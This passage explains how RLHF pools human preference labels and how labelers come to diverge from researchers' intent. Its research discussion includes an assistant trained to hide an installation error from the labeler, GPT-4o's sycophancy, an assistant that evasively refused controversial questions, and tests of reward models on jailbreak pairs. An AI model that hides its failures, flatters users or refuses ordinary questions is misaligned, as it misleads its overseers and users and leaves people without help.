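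So B can be a reasonable compromise, as long as the alternatives in the data are the ones it should beat. Researchers who pool labels should check whether the winner changes when they sample responses differently.

### Majority vote and training on all labels

Researchers with several labels per comparison can train on the majority choice alone. If each majority vote matches the majority preference in the population, the fitted reward ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first.

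With few labelers, the result can be different, depending on how many judge each comparison. If three random labelers judge each one, A wins the majority vote against B, and against C, about 65% of the time. These majority labels give A a Borda count of 0.65 and B 0.68, so B still wins. With five labelers, A's majority win rate rises to 68%, and A wins with a Borda count of 0.68 to B's 0.66.

Majority voting also makes a 51% majority look unanimous. Training on all the labels, or on a soft label such as 0.6 for a 60% majority, preserves the size of the majority and gives the Borda result again. None of these methods records which labelers agree with each other across comparisons, so none can find a group with its own consistent preferences.

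*Diverging Preferences* tested whether training on all labels makes reward models less decisive about contested pairs. The researchers trained models with eight billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every label as a separate example. They then measured the average probability that each model gave to whichever response it favored in new pairs:

| Training labels | MultiPref, agreed | MultiPref, contested | HelpSteer2, agreed | HelpSteer2, contested |
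|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.722 |
| All | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.718 | 0.678 |

In the "agreed" pairs, no labeler opposed the majority's choice. Training on all labels made the models less confident about both agreed and contested pairs, so the contested pairs still didn't stand out. In MultiPref, a probability of 0.669 seems far too low for pairs with no dissenters.

The Bradley–Terry formula allows a small score gap between two responses when labelers disagree about which is better, so it doesn't explain the failure on its own. The failure may occur because a model that gives each response a single score can make a pair close only by scoring both responses similarly. If long responses beat most short ones elsewhere in the data, a long response will keep its high score in comparisons where people disagree about length.

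### Reward models that predict a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response. In one version, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts an average score m and a variance v for each response, and calculates

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(v_A + v_B))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Training looks for the averages and variances that make the recorded choices most probable. Another version predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, so it can represent a response that people either love or hate.

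The percentage of labelers who prefer A to B in a single comparison doesn't determine the spread. A difference of 0.52 between the averages with a combined standard deviation of 1 predicts that 70% choose A, and so does a difference of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 10. The model therefore has to learn the spread from patterns across many comparisons. The formula also treats the scores of A and B as independent, although the same person judges both.

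*Diverging Preferences* changed both features by allowing the two scores to be correlated during training and by using ties and preference strengths as well as winners. It treats a score difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training matches the predicted shares of these labels to the observed shares.

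These extra labels let the model distinguish indifference from firm disagreement, which a single reward can't do. Suppose two responses have the same average score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of labelers will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call a tie and that 23% will significantly prefer each response.

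The researchers used AUROC to measure how well different models could find contested pairs. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen contested pair a higher "contested" score than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. Single-score models did slightly worse than guessing, with 0.44 to 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2. The researchers' average-and-variance model reached 0.615 on MultiPref, and a model that predicted the distribution of 1–5 ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both results are about 0.16 above a single-score baseline. The original average-and-variance model by Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, and was much less accurate at predicting which response people preferred.

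An AUROC of 0.648 is useful but weak. If the scores for contested pairs and for other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 20% of the other pairs would catch only about 38% of the contested ones. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. If the HelpSteer2 test relied on the 69 pairs with significant preferences on both sides, the margin of error around 0.648 is about 0.08.

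A distributional model also can't replace repeat items, because the spread it predicts may come from labelers who waver or from labelers with firm but opposite opinions.

### A spread is not the model's own uncertainty

A reward model's estimates can also be uncertain because it was trained on too little data. More data reduces this uncertainty, but not the differences between people's preferences. If ten labels split seven to three, the margin of error around the 70% is about 28 percentage points. A thousand labels with the same split reduce it to about three points, but the population is still divided 70 to 30.

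*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate uncertainty from limited data. One common way is to train several scoring layers from different starting points and measure how much their scores for the same response differ. A prediction about which of two responses is better counts as confident when their score ranges don't overlap. Researchers can use these estimates to decide which comparisons need more labels, or to lower the reward for responses with uncertain scores so that the policy doesn't exploit errors in them.

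This kind of uncertainty can be low even when people disagree. With enough pooled labels from the A, B, C example, all the scoring layers would put B first, even though 60% of people prefer A. The layers may also differ widely over a response to a rare kind of prompt, even if everyone would judge it the same way.

The remedies differ too. Avoiding a response guards against error when the model has little data on it. When people disagree about the response, avoiding it favors whoever dislikes it, which is sometimes right. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, then tested them on pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. A distributional model did so in 32.1% of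 pairs when the researchers ranked answers by their average predicted score, but in 13.4% when they used the first percentile of the predicted scores instead. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. These figures describe the reward models' scores, not the behavior of a chatbot trained on them.

The same caution would do harm in another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which students ask a chatbot about college admissions. Low-income students benefit greatly from information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program, but the high-income majority would rather read something else. Suppose 20% of students value the information at +10 and 80% at −1, compared with an answer that leaves it out. The average is +1.2, but the first percentile is −1, so the cautious rule would withhold the information, as would a majority vote.

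Disagreements with different causes can have the same spread, so the right response depends on why people disagree and what is at stake. If labelers disagree about length, the model can follow the user's taste. If the prompt has two valid readings, it can ask which one the user meant. If some labelers missed a factual error, it should give the correct answer however many of them preferred the wrong one. Disagreement about refusals may call for a fixed rule. *Diverging Preferences* mentions refusing whenever any user thinks the model should, but that lets the most cautious person decide for everyone.

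### Separate rewards for separate groups

If researchers know which labels came from the same person, they can learn several rewards. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this with expectation-maximization, which alternates between assigning each labeler to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting each model to the labelers assigned to it. This produces one reward for each group of labelers it finds, and these groups need not match any demographic category.

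Researchers then need an objective that combines the rewards if they want a single policy. *MPO* (2025) describes two common choices, a weighted sum of the rewards and the max-min objective that Chakraborty and colleagues use. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, max-min chooses the policy π that maximizes

min over groups g of (average reward r_g of π's responses)

It makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. If the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1, it favors B, because the lowest value either group gives B is 0.9, compared with 0 for A.

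Chakraborty and colleagues support the approach with what they call an impossibility result. They prove that a policy trained on one pooled reward falls further short of the best policy for a group when the group's preferences are more distinctive and its share of the population is smaller. They also trained a model to write movie reviews for a majority that wanted positive sentiment and a minority that wanted concision. With one pooled reward, the model learned to write positive reviews but not concise ones. According to *Diverging Preferences*, this work simulated disagreement using features and frequencies that the researchers chose, so it doesn't establish how large the problem is among real labelers.

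The theorem also supports max-min less than it may seem to. Its benchmark is a separate ideal policy for each group, and no single policy can match them all if they differ. Max-min only distributes the shortfall differently, sometimes with a large loss for most people. Suppose 99% of people value A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the remaining 1% value A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. Max-min chooses B, which gives the small group 0.1 more than A would and everyone else 0.5 less. If the procedure has mistaken careless labelers for a real group, choosing B benefits nobody.

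Max-min also depends on a zero point that preference labels can't determine. Suppose one group's rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, and another's are 0 for A and 1 for B. The lowest reward is 0 under A and 1 under B, so B wins. Now add 3 to both of the second group's rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model this changes none of its predicted choices, but the lowest reward is now 2 under A and 1 under B, so A wins. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the preference data. That excludes max-min unless researchers also choose a zero point, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model.

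Shirali and colleagues favor the average reward, which weights people equally. But Bradley–Terry rewards measure how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Someone who picks A over B 99% of the time has a reward gap of 4.6 in favor of A, and someone who picks B 70% of the time has a gap of 0.85 in favor of B. In an average, the first person outweighs five people like the second, although all six may care equally.

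Shirali and colleagues show that learning the average also requires some information about who gave which label, though even a second label from the same person allows an approximate correction. This correction applies to direct alignment, which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. They also prove that when every type of person labels every comparison, direct alignment learns exactly the right policy only if it ignores all comparisons on which the types disagree. Researchers who want to use the disputed comparisons need to train separate reward models and average them, which takes more resources.

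Another option is to keep several rewards without assigning people to groups. Halpern and colleagues describe an ensemble of rewards whose combined choices match the observed splits. In the 60–40 example, the ensemble would give 60% of the weight to a reward that ranks the answers A, B, C and 40% to one that ranks them B, C, A. A chatbot could offer both groups' favorites, let users choose between them, or draw one at random.

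The splits don't always identify the ensemble, however. If labelers are evenly divided on all three pairs, half of them may rank A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, which makes B everyone's second choice. But half may instead rank B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, which makes A everyone's second choice. Researchers would need several comparisons from each person to tell these cases apart.

### Choosing the voting rule deliberately

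Researchers can also choose a voting rule instead of accepting the one that pooling implies. Several recent papers study maximal lotteries, a rule that gives each response a probability instead of picking one winner. It starts from the win rate for every pair and finds a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. If one response beats every other in head-to-head votes, it gets a probability of 1, so A wins the 60–40 example. Borda count does not guarantee that such a response wins, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, lists this among the known problems of pooled training.

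Mixtures become useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If a model always gave the same response, two-thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative. The maximal lottery gives each response a one-third probability.

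Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then trains the policy against versions of itself until no other policy would beat it in more than half of comparisons. It never reduces preferences to a single score per response. But it can disregard minorities as much as a majority vote does, because a response that wins every comparison with 51% support gets all the probability. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can also change its result, though exact copies can't.

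Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the rules by how much average value they can lose. A method's distortion is the highest average value that any policy could achieve, divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. The researchers assume that people value responses from 0 to 1 and follow their own Bradley–Terry models, with a number s (β in the paper) that describes how reliably they choose the response they value more. With one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

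(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

in some cases. When s = 1, people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. When s = 5, they do so 99% of the time, and the limit is 2.5. More reliable choices make the problem harder, because people who nearly always choose their favorite reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

Nash learning reaches this limit, so no method has a better worst case. For large s, the worst-case distortion of a pooled reward is at least about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with s when there is a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting model. Pooling can still do better in particular cases. For example, in the population that valued B at 0.94 on average and A at 0.60, Nash learning would choose A, while Borda count would choose B.

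More informative labels would help any of these rules. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person reveal the mix of preferences in the population. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### One policy for everyone, or several?

All of these rules must disappoint some users if everyone gets the same policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest case. Half of all users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other half value A at 0 and B at 1. Any single policy achieves an average value of 0.5, while a policy that uses each user's type to choose the response achieves 1.

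Their method learns a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. Groups that don't overlap are easy to handle, because researchers can apply Nash learning to each one separately. But a user may be young, rural and religious, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most of them with little data. The method keeps a set of response probabilities for each group, combines those of the groups a user belongs to, and updates them using that user's one comparison. It guarantees every group the same worst-case distortion as Nash learning does for the whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. Meeting this guarantee for a group with 1% of users takes about 50 times as much total data as for a group with 50%.

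Brodkey and colleagues tested the method with people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. On average, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning, so the best single choice for that group would have been 8% better than what it got from the new method and 28% better than what it got from Nash learning. This supports the theory, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing text. Their second test used ratings that a language model had made up.

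They also prove that the worst-case limit doesn't improve when the available information about users is unrelated to their preferences. This matters in practice because labelers' backgrounds often explain little of their disagreement.

A person's own choices should be more informative. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few shared rewards, such as one for completeness and one for brevity, and use a handful of each user's choices to estimate how much weight that user gives each one. But a handful may be too few if people choose inconsistently. Someone who prefers complete answers 70% of the time will choose the short one in at least three of five comparisons about 16% of the time. They would then get the wrong style until the system collected more feedback.

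Shirali and colleagues give two reasons to keep a single policy. The system may not know a user's type when it answers, and a widely accepted standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual preferences. Halpern and colleagues add that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

These reasons are weak for disagreements about style. Giving short summaries to people who like them doesn't affect anyone else, and a wrong guess about what someone likes is easy to correct. The reasons are much stronger when the answer is a matter of fact or affects someone besides the user. If one user wants advice on hitting a dog and another thinks nobody should get it, giving each the answer they prefer doesn't settle their disagreement, because the second user objects to what the first receives.

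## How do labels come to differ from what the researchers meant, and how is that corrected?

Any method of combining labels assumes that labelers judged what the researchers wanted them to judge. In 2019, when OpenAI first tried to train summarizers on human preferences, the labelers apparently didn't, and no one noticed the problem while the labels were being collected.

### How a summarizer learned to copy

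In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues hired labelers through Scale AI to choose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or news article. The instructions for Reddit posts were only a few lines long. They described a good summary as one that was useful, accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own, and a bad one as including information that wasn't in the text. The researchers also supplied about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. They told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't tell them to penalize copying.

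After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. In the human-written summaries, only about 1% of sentences for Reddit and 3% for news came word for word from the source. The model copied selectively. It usually started a news summary with the article's first three words, but almost never did so when the article opened with an uninformative preamble.

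By a majority vote of three, the labelers preferred the model's summary to the human-written one on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they preferred a summary that simply copied the first three sentences to the trained model's, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When they checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, while a model trained only to imitate human summaries was accurate on 8 and 19. Labelers who had to penalize inaccuracy therefore had a good reason to choose copied sentences, and the problem was what the instructions left out.

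That doesn't explain why labelers also rejected the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labelers wanted to work quickly and took the shortcut of checking whether a summary copied the text, which takes very little time. A new line in the instructions would help labelers who didn't know that copying was undesirable, but it might not change the behavior of those who were saving time.

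The labelers also seem to have shared a standard of their own, judging by how often they agreed. The researchers measured agreement on summaries and on choosing the most positive continuation of a story. With four options, random guessing would give 25% agreement.

| Who is being compared | Story continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2% | 46% ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5% | 38% ± 5% |
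| Two researchers | 62% ± 5% | 61% ± 5% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, which appears to be a mix-up.

Suppose that labelers answer as a researcher would with probability λ and otherwise pick at random. If two researchers agree at rate b, then

agreement between labelers = 0.25 + λ² · (b − 0.25)

agreement between a researcher and a labeler = 0.25 + λ · (b − 0.25)

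For story continuations, the agreement between labelers implies that λ is about 0.59. Labelers and researchers should then agree 47% of the time, which is close to the observed 44%. For Reddit summaries, λ is about 0.76 and the predicted agreement is 52%, but labelers and researchers agreed only 38% of the time. So the story labelers seem to have applied the researchers' criteria with more noise, while the summary labelers seem to have agreed with each other partly for reasons the researchers didn't share. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the sample was 100 queries and part of the gap could arise if labelers guessed much more on some posts than on others.

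Scale's quality checks may have reinforced the problem. The company tested freelancers on items where several trusted labelers had agreed and removed those who did badly. If the trusted labelers preferred copied sentences, this check would have penalized anyone who didn't. Scale sometimes compared labels with a small number of the researchers' own. New labels had to arrive within about 30 minutes because the model was training on them continuously, so bad labels could enter the training data before anyone noticed.

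### Closer contact with labelers

Stiennon and colleagues reorganized the labeling for their 2020 study. They first compared many summaries themselves, alongside a few labelers, and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions. New labelers completed a paid training period, and on some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid by the hour, so labelers earned nothing extra by rushing.

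Labelers also had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post. This helps because someone who has already read the post may not notice that a summary leaves out a detail, such as the bicycle trip to the beach.

During the main collection, the researchers showed labelers the cases in the shared pool on which they had disagreed. They also answered questions in a chat room, during office hours and on video calls. To check for drift, the researchers included comparisons between human-written summaries and an early model's summaries in most batches. A change in how often labelers chose each source would probably have meant that their standard had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant. However, this check can't detect a misreading present from the first batch.

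On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. In the study's main evaluation, labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with researchers equally often. If two groups apply the same standard with equal care, all of these rates should be about the same. They nearly are, although they come from different sets of comparisons. This is good evidence that labelers and researchers by then understood the task in much the same way.

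Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Either most of their disagreements were slips they could settle by talking, or some researchers gave in. If the answer after discussion is the intended label, two researchers who agree 73% of the time when working separately would each give it about 84% of the time. A labeler who always gave the intended label would therefore match a single researcher on only about 84% of comparisons. A labeler who matches a single researcher 77% of the time would be giving the intended label about 90% of the time, though the margin of error on the researchers' own agreement means this figure could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 94%.

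The majority vote of three labelers also matched the researchers more often than single labels did, because the other two often outvoted one person's mistake. Voting didn't help in 2019, when the 96% preference for copied summaries was already the result of a majority vote.

The 2020 study can't show which of its changes mattered, because the team made so many at once. Some of the agreement must also come from selection, since the researchers dismissed the lowest-performing labelers and judged performance partly by how often labelers agreed with the researchers.

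### Leaving "helpful" to the labelers

The AI company Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let labelers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They chose labelers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well.

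Bai and colleagues later compared the labels on about 320 samples with their own judgments and found roughly 63% agreement, which they call poor. That is only 13 points better than guessing, with a margin of error of about five points. They also suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

Their largest reward model, trained on the labelers' judgments, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did. Training averages out random mistakes but not shared misreadings, so if this small difference is real, at least some of the labelers' disagreement with the researchers came from random mistakes.

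The rest is hard to call divergence from intent, because the researchers had deliberately not specified what they wanted. Labelers who read "helpful" differently hadn't broken any instruction. The 63% mostly measures how far the labelers' intuitions were from the researchers'.

When the team reviewed its labelers, it also found that about 20 of them had supplied around 80% of the data. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), people have used the resulting dataset to train more than 200 models, so a few labelers' ideas of helpfulness may have influenced many models.

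The labeling task also left out some of what the researchers wanted. To collect data on harmlessness, labelers tried to provoke the model and then chose the more harmful of two responses, and training favored the other one. An evasive answer is rarely the more harmful of the two, so this procedure favors evasion. Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* says that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of a conversation. The researchers saw this as a problem, but the labelers had answered the question they were asked, and more careful labelers would have rewarded evasion even more consistently.

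OpenAI gave labelers somewhat more guidance for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It hired about 40 contractors using a test of how well they recognized harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. These labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had produced none of the training data did so 77.3% of the time. The task was therefore clear enough for people to judge outputs fairly consistently, but they may not have judged them as the researchers would have.

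The criteria could also conflict, for example when a user asked for something harmful. The researchers prioritized helpfulness during training, so a labeler who put safety first would have departed from their intent, although another project might have wanted that label.

### Beliefs about the model

Labelers may understand the instructions and want the same outcome as the researchers, but still choose differently because they have different expectations of what the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but if it sometimes swerves, a labeler who rewards the short road may be training it to take a route where it could go off the cliff.

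They tested whether such beliefs affect labels by showing people videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group saw the car drive safely, another saw it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car was faster and the other more cautious.

People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 66% of the time, assuming no ties. Neither group differed detectably from the group without a video, so the experiment doesn't show that people's ordinary expectations distort their labels. The researchers excluded 113 of the 259 participants through quality checks and used only answers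 that people gave with the highest confidence.

Correct beliefs about how well an agent controls its moves don't always produce the best training data either. In a computer simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal while avoiding cliffs, and replaced some of its moves with random ones. When half of its moves were random, labels that took this into account led to a better average score (−7.36) than labels that assumed perfect control (−8.45). But when only a tenth were random, the labels that assumed perfect control led to the better score (3.11, compared with 1.47).

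The researchers recommend telling labelers about a model's known limitations, or regularly showing them what the current version does. For a summarizer, labelers could see a random sample of its summaries before they start. Otherwise, a labeler who expects a capable model to fill in missing details correctly might reward summaries that guess.

### Errors that labelers can't see

Labelers can't detect some mistakes from the information on the screen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software. In one run, the installation fails and the labeler sees an error message. In another, it also fails, but the assistant has redirected the message where the labeler won't see it. The labeler prefers the second run because no error appears, so training rewards the assistant for hiding its failure.

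Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and a successful one 0, and a labeler compares two failed runs, one of which hides its error message. The labeler thinks a run with no visible error has a 10% chance of having failed, so the run with the hidden error seems to be worth −0.5, while the other seems to be worth −5. Given this apparent gap of 4.5, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the labeler will choose the run with the hidden error 99% of the time, even though both runs are worth −5.

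Lang and colleagues prove that standard training can produce two faults when labelers see only part of what happens. A model may look better than it is, as in this example. It may also waste effort on looking good, such as by filling the screen with detailed logs that nobody needs. Under their assumptions, if the policy that training favors is not the best one, it has at least one of these faults.

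A labeler can also have all the relevant text but lack the knowledge to judge it. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a question about how American presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a confident explanation with a false number of electors. The reward model scored the false explanation much higher. The researchers had written both answers, so the answers weren't typical of the model's training data, but the researchers had seen a similar weakness in their labelers. Although they had told labelers that lying isn't helpful, the labelers often preferred responses with broken web links. The researchers hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking.

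When labelers can't see an error, researchers can show them the complete log, give them time and tools to check facts, or hire people who know the subject. Telling labelers to be more careful won't help. Researchers can also model what the labeler believed when choosing. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true reward, but in other cases the labels fit several rewards that would lead to very different behavior.

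### When users approve of flattery

Chatbot users also label responses by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

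The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The company had also focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A modest change in the weight of one reward can reverse a model's behavior. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.8 points higher on user approval. If the two rewards count equally, the frank answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. If approval counts one and a half times as much, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. With β = 0.05, as in the summarization study, the policy that exactly maximizes the reward would divide the starting odds of flattery by 55 in the first case and multiply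 them by 55 in the second.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, reports that testers were told to look at tone and style but not sycophancy, and that some of them still thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because it had done well in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. But if those tests mainly recorded whether users liked the model, they measured much the same thing as the clicks, so agreement between the two was weak evidence that the model was good for people.

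Users who clicked thumbs-up on flattery may have done so because they liked the answer, not by mistake. But OpenAI also wanted to know whether the answer was honest and would serve the user well later, which can't be learned from a click. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI thinks the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The distinction seems reasonable, because a complaint about a broken answer is easier to interpret than approval of a pleasant one.

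Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying afterwards that problems with a model's personality or behavior should be enough to stop a release. Under such a rule, testers' unease would count for more against good A/B results, but only if someone asks testers about the right problems.

### Correcting a shared misreading

More votes under the same instructions only make a shared misreading look more certain. To correct it, researchers have to change the instructions, the task or the information that labelers have.

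Researchers can add a missing rule, but a short rule can overcorrect. If the 2019 instructions had simply banned copying, labelers might have rewarded models that paraphrased inaccurately. The model trained to imitate human summaries rarely copied, but its summaries were inaccurate for 22 of the 30 Reddit posts the researchers checked. A better rule would rank the qualities, such as "prefer a summary in its own words if it is equally accurate". Researchers can test the wording on a few labelers before using it for thousands of comparisons.

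New instructions don't change the labels already in the dataset. Suppose it contains 60,000 labels on pairs in which one summary copies and the other paraphrases equally well, and 60% of those labels favor the copy. After the researchers revise the instructions, only 20% of new labels do. If they add 10,000 new labels to the old ones, 54% of the combined labels favor the copy. They would need more than 20,000 new labels to reverse the majority. It would take less work to relabel a random sample under the new instructions, find out which types of comparison get different labels, and then relabel or drop the old labels of those types.

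Calibration items are comparisons that the researchers have already labeled, so labelers can check their own answers against the intended ones. They work best when they include cases where a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose a careful labeler gives the intended label 90% of the time, and someone who always picks the summary that copies more gives it 70% of the time. On ten ordinary items, the second person has a 15% chance of scoring nine or ten. If the researchers choose ten items on which the summary that copies more is clearly worse, that person scores zero.

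The researchers should also explain their answers, as Stiennon and colleagues did on some comparisons during training. Labelers who learn only which summary was right may remember the answer without understanding the rule. A second set of items, labeled without feedback, can show whether they apply the rule to new posts.

Labelers who take shortcuts may need a different task. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or to propose a correction. Two labelers may disagree about which problem is worse but agree that both are real. On the short beach-date summary, one might write that it leaves out the weather and another that it doesn't mention the bicycles. Somebody who had only checked for copied sentences couldn't write either comment. Writing comments takes longer per comparison, so the researchers would get fewer labels for their money.

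A rubric breaks an overall judgment into separate criteria and gives instructions for scoring each one. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary with any detail that wasn't in the original post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy, so labelers didn't have to decide for themselves how serious an invented detail was.

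Rubrics also show disagreements about priorities. Suppose every labeler gives the complete beach-date summary 7 for accuracy, 7 for coverage and 4 for concision, and gives the short one 7, 3 and 7. With equal weights, the complete summary wins 18 to 17. If concision counts double, the short one wins 24 to 22. Only the weights change the result, and researchers can choose, state and change them without collecting new labels.

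*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu et al., 2024) breaks the desired behavior into simple statements about a response, such as "it contains an apology" or "it judges the user." A language model checks the statements, and a weighted combination of the results becomes part of the reward. Researchers who want fewer apologies can change a rule instead of retraining their labelers.

Neither method can supply a criterion that the researchers haven't thought of. A rubric based on the 2019 instructions would have covered usefulness, accuracy, important points and whether the summary made sense on its own. A few well-chosen sentences copied from an article could get full marks on all four. Similarly, OpenAI's testers noticed in 2025 that something was off but had no instructions that covered it. An open question such as "Is anything else wrong with this response?" lets labelers report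 problems that the rubric leaves out, provided someone reads the answers.

### When should the researchers yield?

All of these corrections depend on the researchers being right. Stiennon and colleagues had reason to doubt that they were right when their labelers, like those in 2019, preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. This time the researchers looked at individual judgments and read the labelers' explanations.

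In 20 of the 143 cases the researchers examined, labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the human-written summary. Thirteen of those 20 summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

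This casts some doubt on the researchers' 2019 judgment that the human-written summaries were better. The labelers may have been taking a shortcut, but in some cases they may have noticed real faults that the researchers had missed. This doesn't show that copying is a good way to summarize, because the 20 cases were the ones that most strongly favored copying, and the copied sentences were about 50% longer than the human-written summaries. Adjusting for length reduced the copied sentences' lead in overall quality from 0.69 points to 0.14 on the seven-point scale.

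The researchers' intent can also be too vague to settle a dispute. In one Reddit post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covered both the dress and her problems with the bridal party, but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second. The instructions ranked capturing the essence of a post above accuracy but left such trade-offs open, so neither group had clearly departed from them.

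On the hardest comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. A labeler who disagrees with one researcher might well agree with another, so it makes little sense to count the disagreement as the labeler's mistake. The researchers could discuss the case and write a rule that settles it. If they still disagree, they should probably accept both answers.

Researchers' intentions can be clear and consistent but still bad for users. A company might define a helpful response as one that keeps people talking, and labelers who preferred short, complete answers would then look unreliable. Dismissing labelers for low agreement with the researchers makes such mistakes harder to discover, because it removes the people most likely to object. Reading a labeler's explanations before deciding whether to dismiss that person is an easy precaution.

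Researchers can also give labelers a way to report problems during training. In the 2019 work, a programming error reversed the reward, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which the instructions had told labelers to rate very low. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They later suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run that has gone wrong.

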